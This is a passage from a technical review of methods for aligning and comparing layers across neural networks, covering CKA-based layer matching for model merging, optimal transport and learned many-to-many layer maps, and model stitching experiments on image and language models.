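Nguyen and colleagues merged ResNet34 and ResNet18, two image classifiers with 34 and 18 layers. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the merged network's accuracy was 65.7%, versus about 93% for each parent. After further training it reached 93.67%, slightly above the 93.52% ResNet34 reached with the same further training. The gains on two harder image sets were also under one percentage point.

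In a related experiment, they copied ResNet18's weights into ResNet34 and then merged the result with the original ResNet34. Using their layer map instead of an older matching rule raised accuracy from 18.3% to 61.3% before further training, but only from 93.66% to 93.86% afterwards.

These results are weak evidence that CKA matches the right layers. For ResNets, Nguyen and colleagues align blocks of layers separately within each of the network's stages, and ResNet18 has only two blocks per stage. Their definition requires the first and last blocks to be matched, which already determines the whole map.

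In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues merged a five-layer network and a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, using each of the ten possible increasing maps. In one version of the merging step, the map their algorithm chose gave the best average accuracy, 94.0%. But all six maps that matched the networks' first layers to each other scored between 92.2% and 94.0%, and scores typically varied by one to two points between training runs. The other four maps scored between 51% and 57%.

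The chosen map matched the last layer of the small network to layer 5 of the large one. Without the rule that last layers must match, the algorithm chose layer 3, and the merged network did about equally well, at 93.9% accuracy. Accuracy therefore couldn't show which match was right.

In *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) divide the deeper network into as many consecutive segments as the shallower network has layers. Their segment-wise method maximises the CKA between the last layer of each segment and the corresponding layer of the shallower network, using essentially the same recursion as Nguyen and colleagues. The layer-wise method includes every layer in the segment, so it resembles dynamic time warping in which only the shallower network's layers can match several layers.

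In the image experiments, each parent learned half of the classes, and the merged network had to tell all of them apart. The table gives its accuracy (in %) with the better of two ways of combining neurons:

| Networks and image set | Parents of equal depth | Segment-wise | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet26 and ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| ResNet26 and ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
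| VGG13 and VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50, ImageNet | 32.3 | 32.6 | 32.7 |

Merging networks of different depths works about as well as merging networks of the same depth, except for VGG. The two alignment methods perform about equally here, though the layer-wise method was up to two points better with the other way of combining neurons. On ImageNet, merged networks scored lower than either parent alone, each of which scored about 37%.

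Xu and colleagues also tested BERT language models. They lengthened 12-layer models to 17 layers by repeating some layers, fine-tuned them, and merged them with ordinary 12-layer ones. They measured the loss barrier, which is how far the error rises above the two models' average as the weights change from one model's to the other's. The barrier was lower than for plain averaging of equal-depth models on six of eight language tasks, and higher on the other two.

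H-GRAMA is a merging method for graph neural networks, which classify items in a web of links, such as papers that cite one another. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, match the two inputs and the two last layers as fixed anchors, and fill in the rest with

$$P(i,j)=S_{ij}+\max\{P(i-1,j-1),\;P(i-1,j)-\gamma\delta_{ij},\;P(i,j-1)-\gamma\delta_{ij}\}.$$

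Here $S_{ij}$ is the CKA score, and $\delta_{ij}=|i/L_A-j/L_B|$ is the difference in relative depth, where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the numbers of layers. The recursion is closer to warping with a penalty for straying from the diagonal than to alignment with gaps. The paper calls $\gamma\delta_{ij}$ a gap penalty, but a sideways step also adds $S_{ij}$, which a true gap wouldn't. H-GRAMA then keeps only the pairs that the path reached by a diagonal step.

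This recursion can fail a null comparison. Suppose two identical two-layer networks have a CKA of 0.6 between neighbouring layers. A detour on the way to the pair (1, 1) adds 0.6 to the path's score and incurs a penalty of only $\gamma/2$. For any $\gamma$ below 1.2 the detour scores higher, so the path reaches (1, 1) by a sideways step and the method doesn't match layer 1 to its identical copy.

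Bhattacharya and colleagues measured retention, the merged network's accuracy on each parent's speciality as a share of that parent's own accuracy. It averaged 0.91 and 0.92 for parents with different architectures, but differences in depth lowered it sharply for some combinations. On one citation dataset, merging a graph convolutional network with a graph isomorphism network, another common type, gave a retention of 0.62 to 0.90 when both had two layers, but 0.35 to 0.44 when the isomorphism network had three. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the isomorphism network's more complicated layers, which a rotation can't map well. The networks in these tests had only two or three layers, so once the anchors were in place, at most one layer of the shallower network remained to be matched.

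### Matching tokens when models split the input differently

CKA compares activation tables row by row, which is a problem when two inputs, or two models' versions of one input, contain different numbers of tokens. Order-preserving alignment can help here too. It assumes that matching items appear in the same order, which is a safer assumption for words than for layers. For example, a spoken question and its transcript contain the same words in the same order.

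In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied language models that accept both speech and text. A spoken question produces many more tokens than a written one, so they used dynamic time warping at a single layer to match slices of speech to text tokens. They used the same matching for every layer and averaged the speech activations matched to each text token. They then computed CKA between every speech layer and every text layer.

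The result depended on the layer they used for warping. They plotted the best-matching text layer for each speech layer and measured how well a straight line fitted the points. The fit ($R^2$) was at most 0.75 with warping at the input layer and at least 0.80 with warping at layer 5, 10 or 20, probably because speech and text are not yet comparable when they enter the model. Restricting the path to a band of width 64 changed nothing.

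To check that the similarity between speech and text was real, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the text positions 20 times. In both models and on both question sets, CKA rose 0.09 to 0.13 more from early to middle layers with the true order than with the shuffled order. They also compared matched questions with mismatched ones using one activation per question, which requires no warping. Only one of the four combinations of model and question set met all three of the study's criteria, so some of the apparent similarity may depend on the token matching.

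The models also used these similar activations differently. For questions that one model answered correctly in text but not in speech, the middle-layer activations were similar for both versions, but the later layers favoured the right answer less strongly when the question was spoken. A good alignment therefore doesn't show that two sets of activations have the same effect.

A simpler method works for written text and needs no similarity scores. Language models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the text of the next token in each model. If the texts differ, they add the next token to the shorter one, repeating this until the two match. They keep only the activation of the last token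 on each side, here "1989" in one model and "9" in the other.

This procedure fully aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. When it finds no match, it discards the rest of the text. Emoji, unusual quotation marks and box-drawing characters caused many of the 17 failures. Fourteen of the failures were in conversations, which could matter for a study of chat-tuning, though the total is small.

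A less visible problem is that the activation at "9" may partly reflect its place at the end of a longer number. A difference between tokenizers could then look like a difference between models. Base and tuned models usually share a tokenizer, so they mostly avoid this problem.

### Judging an alignment against chance

All of these algorithms return a best alignment, even for unrelated sequences. Hwa and Lässig describe a standard check from bioinformatics, the shuffling method. It involves shuffling the letters of a sequence many times, aligning each shuffled version with the same settings, and counting how often the score is at least as high as the original sequence's score.

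The worked example fails this check. Model B's four layers have 24 possible orders, and Needleman-Wunsch scores 1.0 on the four that keep B1, B3 and B4 in the same relative order, regardless of where B2 falls. A random order would therefore match the real order's score a sixth of the time.

Deeper models have far more possible layer orders, but shuffling their layers is too easy a test to pass because it destroys the resemblance between neighbouring layers. A score that beats the shuffled ones may show only that both models change gradually from input to output. A fairer test would keep the layers in order and shuffle the inputs for one model, so that its activations for a medical question are compared with the other model's activations for a football report. Another would align untrained models with the same architectures.

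The scoring settings also affect how well unrelated sequences align by chance. Hwa and Lässig analysed the alignment of random sequences and found a sharp transition as the penalties for gaps and mismatches increase. With small penalties, the best local alignment of two unrelated sequences grows in proportion to their length, while with large penalties it grows only with the logarithm of the length. Weak but real similarities are easiest to detect when the penalties are just above the transition.

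Ordinary CKA could easily give unrelated layers positive alignment scores. If unrelated layers have a CKA of about 0.80, as wide ones can, subtracting 0.5 gives every pair a score of about +0.3, and Smith-Waterman would then align two unrelated models from end to end. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because the same subtraction gives unrelated layers a score of about −0.5.

The statistics used for aligning biological sequences don't transfer directly to layers. Patil and colleagues, who aligned sequences of events from task demonstrations, explain that these methods assume a small number of element types, such as 20. With too many types, good alignments become indistinguishable from random ones. Layers don't come in recurring types, so the distribution of alignment scores expected by chance has to come from experiments on models.

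The merging studies judge their layer maps by the merged network's accuracy rather than by comparing alignment scores with chance. Hsu and colleagues shuffle text positions, which is closer to what biologists do, but this tests the matching of tokens rather than layers.

### A base model and its tuned version

The studies above align layers to merge or compare networks, and none uses the alignment to locate what fine-tuning changed. Alignment would probably help little with that, because each tuned layer started as a copy of the base layer with the same number. The expected path is therefore the diagonal, and finding it reveals nothing about the change.

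In the comparison of OLMo2-32B before and after fine-tuning, each of the first 56 layers had a CKA above 0.98 with its own counterpart, so Needleman-Wunsch would almost always match these layers to their counterparts. With the settings from the worked example, shifting a run of layers by one place removes one match and adds two gaps, which lowers the score by at least 0.68. Each shifted pair can raise the score by at most 0.02, so more than 34 consecutive layers would have to match their shifted partners perfectly before the shift gave a higher score.

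Warping has the opposite weakness, because its only penalty for a detour is the distance added by the extra pair. Suppose several layers in a row have a CKA of 0.98 with their own counterparts and 0.985 with the next layer up. If distance is 1 − CKA, five shifted pairs total 0.075, less than the 0.08 for the four diagonal pairs they replace, so the path leaves the diagonal. A CKA difference of 0.005 could easily come from the choice of inputs, so one would want to check whether the detour also appears with a new sample of text before interpreting it.

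A detour that did survive might mean that the tuned model reaches a certain kind of representation a layer or two earlier than the base model. This would locate a change by layer, but it wouldn't identify the feature involved or show that the shift affects the model's answers. If the path stays on the diagonal, the alignment gives only the distance between each pair of layers, which is 1 minus their CKA score. Those scores were available before the alignment, and they can still miss changes in low-variance directions.

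Alignment is more useful when developers change a model's depth before training it further, as with Xu and colleagues' lengthened BERT models. These models would also make a good test, because each repeated layer started as an exact copy of another, so the correct layer map is known. One could check whether warping matches both copies to the original layer, whether Needleman-Wunsch leaves one copy unmatched, and how much fine-tuning it takes before either algorithm matches layers incorrectly.

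## Layer maps that link many layers to many

A many-to-many layer map is a table of weights, so it can show that a layer corresponds mostly to one layer of the other model and a little to the next. Needleman-Wunsch matches each layer to at most one other, and dynamic time warping can match a layer to several but doesn't weight the matches. Most of the methods below translate activations from one model, the source, into the space of another, the target.

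### Pairing by relative depth

The simplest layer map pairs layers at the same relative depth in their models, without using the activations. If the source has $L_s$ layers and the target has $L_t$, target layer $\ell$ is paired with source layer $\lfloor \ell L_s/L_t \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a six-layer source and a four-layer target, target layers 1 to 4 are paired with source layers 1, 3, 4 and 6, and source layers 2 and 5 are unused.

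Some evidence supports this rule. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) used nearest neighbours to compare every layer of one language model with every layer of another, for many pairs of models. The most similar layers were at similar relative depths, and no pair of models departed far from this pattern. Models of very different sizes fitted the rule least well. Their first 15 to 20 layers matched roughly one to one, so most of the difference in depth was in the later layers.

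Proportional matching leaves open what a deeper model does with its extra layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. If the larger model performed new kinds of computation, some of its layers should be hard to predict from the smaller model. The results instead suggested that the larger model is a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, with each layer making a smaller change. If so, a layer of the smaller model corresponds to a range of layers in the larger one, and matching it to any single layer is an approximation.

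### Transport plans

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about moving goods from several origins to several destinations at the lowest cost. A transport plan is a table of how much goes from each origin to each destination. Take two models with two layers each, and give every layer a weight of 0.5 to send or receive. The costs of matching them are:

| Cost | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
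| A2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

B1 is the better match for both A1 and A2, but it has room for only one of them. Sending A1 to B1 and A2 to B2 gives a total mismatch of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Sending A1 to B2 and A2 to B1 gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is lower, so this is the best plan. It reverses the order of the layers, which monotone alignment does not allow.

Shah and Khosla solve two such problems, one inside the other. The inner problem takes one layer from each model and matches their individual coordinates. The cost of matching coordinate $i$ to coordinate $j$ is $1-\rho_{ij}$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their values across the inputs. The cost of the cheapest plan $Q$ then serves as the distance between the two layers:

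$$C_{\ell m}=\min_{Q}\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}(1-\rho_{ij}).$$

The outer problem finds the layer plan $P$ that minimises $\sum_{\ell,m}P_{\ell m}C_{\ell m}$, where the $C_{\ell m}$ are these distances. If one model has $L$ layers and the other has $M$, each row of $P$ must sum to $1/L$ and each column to $1/M$.

These fixed sums mean that some of the spreading in a transport plan is bookkeeping. Consider the three-layer and four-layer models from the previous section, with 1 minus similarity as the cost. The best plan, in twelfths, is:

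| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each layer of A has 4/12 to send and each layer of B can receive at most 3/12, so every A layer has to split its share between B layers, however similar the layers are. If the models had the same depth, some optimal plan would always match layers one to one, as Shah and Khosla show. A many-to-many plan alone is therefore not evidence that the models divide computation differently. The plan can show which layers share a match, and Shah and Khosla found that these were mostly neighbours.

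They tested the plans by rebuilding one model's activations from the other's on held-out sentences. For six pairs of Llama and Qwen models, the average correlation with the real activations was between 0.38 and 0.56. Shuffling which layers went together, while keeping the coordinate matching within each pair of layers, lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.05. When they matched regions of the visual cortex between people, the same shuffle lowered the average score much more, from 0.21 to 0.12. On four of the six language model pairs, the shuffled plan scored higher than matching each layer to its single closest partner, so blending several layers apparently helps even if they are the wrong ones.

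The inner problem may partly explain this weak result. It matches individual coordinates, so it would find little in common between a model and a rotated copy of it. Shah and Khosla also tested a version that fits a rotation, which raised the score between the small and large versions of the image model DINOv2 from 0.35 to 0.78. They found it too computationally demanding to run on language models.

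### Merging a large model into a small one

In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both levels of transport to merge language models of different sizes. For each layer of the small model, they converted the weights of the large model's layers into the small model's coordinates and combined them according to the layer plan. They then mixed a little of the result into the small model's most active neurons. A mixing strength of about 0.05 to 0.15 worked best, and larger values lowered accuracy in several subjects.

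Merging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter Malaysian one raised accuracy on Malay exam questions by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the subject, before any further training. The average gain on Indonesian tests was 0.75 points. Accuracy on medical questions improved only after further training, by 1.6 points.

These gains are weak evidence that the plan matched the right layers. After further training, the merged Malaysian model scored 48.8% on humanities questions, up from 42.3% for the original. Merging with a source model of only 1 billion parameters gave 47.7%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on information found only in the larger model.

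### Learning the layer map

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a small network, MATCHA, to produce the layer map, whereas optimal transport determines its map by a rule about totals. MATCHA takes as input the source model's activations at the last token of a prompt, one from each layer ($x_1,\dots,x_{L_s}$).

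Each target layer $\ell$ has a learned vector $q_\ell$, its query, which is the same for every prompt. Each source layer $j$ gets a key, $k_j=x_jW_K$, where $W_K$ is a learned matrix, so the keys change with the prompt. The dot product of a query and a key scores how useful source layer $j$ is for rebuilding target layer $\ell$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{\ell j}=\frac{\exp(q_\ell\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_i \exp(q_\ell\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)},$$

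where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. For example, if source layers 3, 4 and 5 have scaled scores of 1, 2 and 1 and the rest score far lower, their weights are about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The full set of weights is a table with one row per target layer and one column per source layer, which a researcher can read directly.

MATCHA then averages the source activations using these weights and carries the result into the target's space:

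$$z_\ell=\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{\ell j}x_j\Big)W,\qquad \hat y_\ell=z_\ell+\mathrm{FF}(z_\ell).$$

All layers share the projection $W$ and the small correction network FF. Training adjusts every part together to minimise the squared error between $\hat y_\ell$ and the target's real activation.

Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on all 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. They drew the training and validation prompts from 1,030 conversations and tested on 300 other prompts. Their main measure, Recall@1, is the fraction of converted activations whose nearest real target activation comes from the same prompt. Guessing among 300 prompts would score about 0.003.

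They also tested whether a probe built for the target model would work on the source. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer to a trivia question is correct. They applied it to converted source activations and measured the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table shows the results for the 18 pairs that go from "smaller" to "bigger" models. Sudakov and colleagues sort models by number of layers, so this group includes a pair that goes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

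| Method | Layer map | Recall@1 | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | learned blend, varies with the prompt | 0.808 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | one source layer, otherwise as MATCHA | 0.686 | 0.664 |
| Command-V | one source layer, separate linear map per pair | 0.627 | 0.601 |
| CKA | fixed blend weighted by CKA, otherwise as MATCHA | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Optimal transport | fixed blend | 0.037 | 0.652 |

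MATCHA's lead is large on Recall@1 but much smaller on the probe. From deeper to shallower models, MATCHA scored 0.658 on the probe and relative depth scored 0.654, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

Transport's Recall@1 of 0.037 makes it look worse than it is, since its probe score nearly equals that of relative depth. The two scores probably differ because correlation ignores a coordinate's average and scale. Transport can thus reproduce how activations vary between prompts while getting their average and scale wrong. These errors sharply lower Recall@1, which depends on distances, but a probe may still rank the answers fairly well.

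The poor result for CKA shows that blending layers doesn't always help. CKA scores lie between 0 and 1, so without rescaling, a softmax gives the best layer at most $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of the worst. The blend is then close to a plain average of all the layers.

### The shape of the learned maps

Averaged over prompts, MATCHA's maps are roughly monotone, although the architecture does not impose an order. Most of the weight lies near the line that matches layers at the same relative depth. Each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers, and when the models differ in depth, this band often bends away from the line in the middle of the network. Maps that involve Gemma are less clear, and those pairs also score lower.

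To test whether the band matters, Sudakov and colleagues kept only the $k$ source layers with the most weight for each target layer. Scores fell substantially with $k=1$, and the full map scored higher than every reduced one. They appear to have cut down maps that had already learned to use all the layers, which would make this a harsh test. Matching layers by relative depth is a fairer comparison, because a network trained with one source layer from the start can adapt to it. It still scores clearly lower than the full map on Recall@1.

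The maps also vary with the prompt, but it is less clear that this variation reflects anything about the models. A variant with a single learned table for all prompts averaged a Recall@1 of 0.707 over the 42 pairs, below MATCHA at 0.828 and even relative depth at 0.722. Sudakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the correspondence between layers depends on the input.

Another of their variants, however, did well with a fixed map at test time. They trained MATCHA as usual, then averaged its maps over a set of prompts and tested with that average. The fixed map had the lowest reconstruction error of any method on 21 pairs, against 15 for the full version, and it had higher Recall@1 than relative depth on 26. The variant with a single learned table could in principle have learned the same weights, but didn't. Part of the benefit of input-dependent maps may therefore be that they are easier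 to train.

The average map failed badly on some pairs. From the 3-billion-parameter Qwen to Gemma, its Recall@1 was 0.278, compared with 0.782 for the full version. Several of the failures came with large differences between training runs, so how much a map depends on the prompt may be partly due to chance.

### Division of labour or redundancy

A band of weights could mean that several source layers each do part of what one target layer does. It could also arise without any such division, because neighbouring layers share most of the same running sum. Let $u_5$ be what layer 5 adds to the residual stream, so that $h_5=h_4+u_5$. Leaving aside the rescaling that MATCHA applies to each layer, a blend of the two activations is

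$$(1-w)h_4+wh_5=h_4+wu_5.$$

The weight $w$ sets the mix of layers 4 and 5. In the six-layer and four-layer example, target layer 3 is at the same relative depth as source layer 4.5. Relative-depth pairing rounds this down to 4, while an equal blend gives the halfway point. If one model is a stretched version of the other, the halfway point may be the better match.

Rounding can't explain the whole gain, though. Three of the seven models have 28 layers, so matching them by relative depth needs no rounding. For these models, MATCHA's Recall@1 was still 0.833 against 0.727, a gap almost as large as the one for shallower-to-deeper pairs. Models of equal depth may still reach the same stage of processing at slightly different layers, which a blend could also correct.

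Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose layers 4 and 5 both carry the feature that the target layer needs, along with other variation that is equally large in each but uncorrelated between them. An equal blend keeps the feature and halves the variance of the rest, so training would use both layers even if either one contained all the necessary information. The shared projection could widen the band further. Because all layers must use the same $W$, training may give weight to any mixture of layers that fits that matrix, including layers that would match poorly if each pair had its own.

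Better reconstruction alone can't separate these explanations. One test would be to retrain the map without one source layer. If the map performs as well using the neighbouring layers, the withheld layer was redundant. Another test would be to map what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of the running total. Stitching separately tests whether the target model can use the converted activations, by feeding them into its later layers.

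### Base and tuned models

None of the 42 pairs consists of a base model and its fine-tuned version. MATCHA's gains were larger between model families than within them, so a pair that shares its starting weights would probably benefit least. Transport would also add little for such a pair, because its plan, like a monotone alignment, would almost certainly match each layer to the same-numbered layer in the other model.

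A useful control would be to train MATCHA to map a model to itself. Matching each layer only to itself gives a perfect reconstruction in that case, so any band in the learned map would have to come from the method. Without this control, a band between a base model and its fine-tuned version would be hard to interpret.

Any learned feature map can also hide what fine-tuning changed. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $v$ to the activations on every prompt. A map trained to predict the tuned model's activations from the base model's would learn to add $v$ too. The change would then be stored in the map's weights, and the reconstruction error would be too small to reveal it. Subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's would return $v$ directly.

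## Stitching one model's layers onto another's

A similarity score doesn't show whether one model could work with another's activations. Stitching tests this by running the first layers of one model and passing the result to the later layers of the other. Let $A_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ layers of model A, and $B_{>j}$ the layers of model B after layer $j$. The stitched model is

$$B_{>j}\circ S\circ A_{\le i},$$

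which runs from right to left. The stitching layer $S$ is a small trained map, usually $S(h)=hW+b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed offset. The weights of A and B stay frozen. With the six-layer model of width 8 and the four-layer model of width 6, one could run the first three layers of the deeper model, convert each activation with 48 weights and six offsets, and let layers 3 and 4 of the shallower model finish.

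Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of the best stitched model minus the loss of B alone:

$$\min_{S}\mathcal L(B_{>j}\circ S\circ A_{\le i})-\mathcal L(B).$$

If B makes errors on 7% of images and the stitched model on 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. A negative penalty means that B does better with A's early layers than with its own. The penalty for stitching A into B can differ from the penalty for stitching B into A, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions.

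### Two ways to train the stitching layer

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways to find $S$. In direct matching, they run both models on the same inputs, collect A's activations in a table $X$ and B's in a table $Y$, and choose the $W$ that minimises $\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2$. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and it does not use B's later layers.

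In task-loss matching, researchers run the whole stitched model on a task, such as labelling images, and adjust $S$ until the final answers are right. This doesn't require the output of $S$ to resemble B's real activations.

The earlier width-2 example shows how task-loss matching can succeed with activations very different from B's, and how direct matching can fail because of a small error in an important direction. The next layer computes twice the first number plus the second, so B's activation of (3, 1) gives 7. A task-loss stitch could supply (0, 7), which also gives 7, even if B never produces that activation. The target in direct matching is (3, 1), but all errors of the same size count equally. An error of length 1 can leave the output at 7 or change it by as much as about 2.2, depending on its direction.

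### From a way of joining networks to a measure of similarity

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study image classifiers. They joined the lower part of one network to the upper part of another, and many of these "Franken-CNNs" came close to the original accuracy. This sometimes worked for the earliest layers even when the networks had learned different tasks. For example, some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, which classifies objects.

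Two groups independently turned the technique into a measure of similarity in 2021. Bansal and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts and found that they could stitch them together at any layer and lose at most three percentage points of accuracy. When one network had trained with human labels and the other without, the loss was at most five points, although the CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They also improved some networks by replacing their early layers with those of a network that was wider or had trained on more data.

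A powerful enough stitching layer could learn the task by itself, which would make a low penalty meaningless. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two training methods. On ResNet-20, an image classifier, task-loss matching came close to the receiving network's own accuracy at almost every layer. Its worst result, from stitching after the first layer, was 80% of that accuracy. Direct matching worked at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several others. They also found that stitched networks with similarly high accuracy could have quite different CKA scores. At this point, task-loss matching looked like the better test of whether two networks were alike.

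### Layers that match too easily

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched non-corresponding layers too. They trained 16 small image classifiers with 10 to 18 layers and, for all 256 ordered pairs, used task-loss matching to join every block of layers in one network to every block in the other. A late layer could be stitched into almost any proportionally earlier layer of the other network with about 90% accuracy, close to the networks' own. The researchers had expected each layer to match one or two counterparts.

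Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might preserve much more information about the image than researchers usually assume, or at least preserve the information about its class, which is all the task requires. Or the stitching layer might "hack" the receiving network with unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the real ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show which explanation was right.

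In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found strong evidence of unnatural activations. They stitched image networks to themselves, a null comparison in which each layer should match itself best. They also stitched pairs of networks trained from different random starts. The table shows how often the best match was the correct layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18, which has eight blocks to choose from, and 8.3% for the vision transformer, which has 12.

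| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | Transformer, same network | Transformer, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |

Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detectors completely separated the task-loss activations from the real ones. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the stitching layer started as the identity and training moved it away from a perfect match. With direct matching, whenever the stitched network was accurate, its activations also looked normal.

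Direct matching is therefore safer, but it's still a poor way to build a layer map. Between different transformers it was barely better than guessing, and CKA did better on both architectures.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raised a more basic problem in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise the colours of blank images and another to read grey handwritten digits. They then trained a stitching layer so that a red image would produce the answer 0, a green one 1, and so on. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, while the digit network scored 99.0% on real digits. The colour images contained no digits, so the success couldn't have come from shared information about shapes.

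They also replaced the first network with clusters of random vectors. Stitching these into an ImageNet classifier at the third block or later gave 97% to 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs. In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch to make every answer one digit too high. This also worked, especially in later layers.

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. Linear algebra supports this explanation, since an affine map on a layer of width $d$ can send up to $d+1$ points in general position (no three on a line, for example) to any destinations. Such a map can therefore easily rearrange ten tight clusters in a space with hundreds of dimensions, whatever the clusters represent.

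Direct matching doesn't fully avoid this problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one classifier on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class, then stitched it into a classifier trained on ordinary images. In deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the ordinary classifier under every standard training method, including direct matching.

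Their remedy replaces each training image with an altered one that produces nearly the same activations in the first network. They make it by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the activations nearly match. They then train the stitching layer on the altered images, using the second network's responses to them as the target. These responses match those to the original images if the second network ignores the same details as the first. But if it relies on details that the first network ignores, its responses change and the stitching layer learns the wrong map. With this procedure, agreement between the two classifiers quickly fell to chance.

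Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Text consists of discrete tokens, so one can't gradually adjust it from noise as one can an image, but adjusting the vectors that represent the tokens might work.

### What success and failure show

If a stitch trained on task loss succeeds, A's activations distinguish the test inputs well enough for an affine map and B's later layers to produce the right answers. This doesn't show that the two layers correspond or that they hold the same information. Success with direct matching is stronger evidence, because B's later layers then receive a close copy of their usual input. Even so, A and B may rely on different features of the inputs that happen to occur together in the test data.

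Balogh and Jelasity accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two layers differ, but Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good map. One way to check is to stitch a model to itself, where a perfect map is known to exist, so any penalty must come from training. Brown and colleagues ran this control on small language models that differed in one mathematical function inside their layers. Stitching between the two types gave higher penalties than stitching the more difficult type to itself, so poor training couldn't explain the whole penalty. Failure of direct matching is weaker evidence of a difference, because the map may have missed only one small direction that B's later layers depend on.

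The control also helps interpret successful stitches. Smith and colleagues found that stitching a model to itself could raise its accuracy, so the extra layer can improve accuracy by itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore adds the same kind of layer to each model separately before attributing any improvement to combining the models.

### Stitching language models

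The trick with clusters should be harder for a language model, which has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens in many different contexts. A map of width 4,096 can send at most 4,097 points to arbitrary targets. But many tests of fine-tuning have only two outcomes, such as refusing or answering, and a stitch trained on task loss could pass those as easily as it did the test with ten digits.

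Language models also allow some flexibility in which layers can be stitched together. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) stitched models from the OPT, Pythia, Mistral and Llama families and found losses only slightly higher than those of the original models. Activations from the middle of one model could be stitched into a range of layers in another, though later layers worked less well. A low loss therefore doesn't identify one correct pair of layers.

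Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained one map in each direction, and also trained the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller stitched into larger | Larger stitched into smaller |
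|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the six stitched models beats the smaller model alone. Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance, which is fair for GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium. But the first layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma would have done much better with their own model's later layers than with the larger model's.

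The maps were more useful for transferring individual features. Chen and colleagues converted a sparse autoencoder from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one and continued training it there. Reaching around 90% explained variance this way took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the stitch. They also transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

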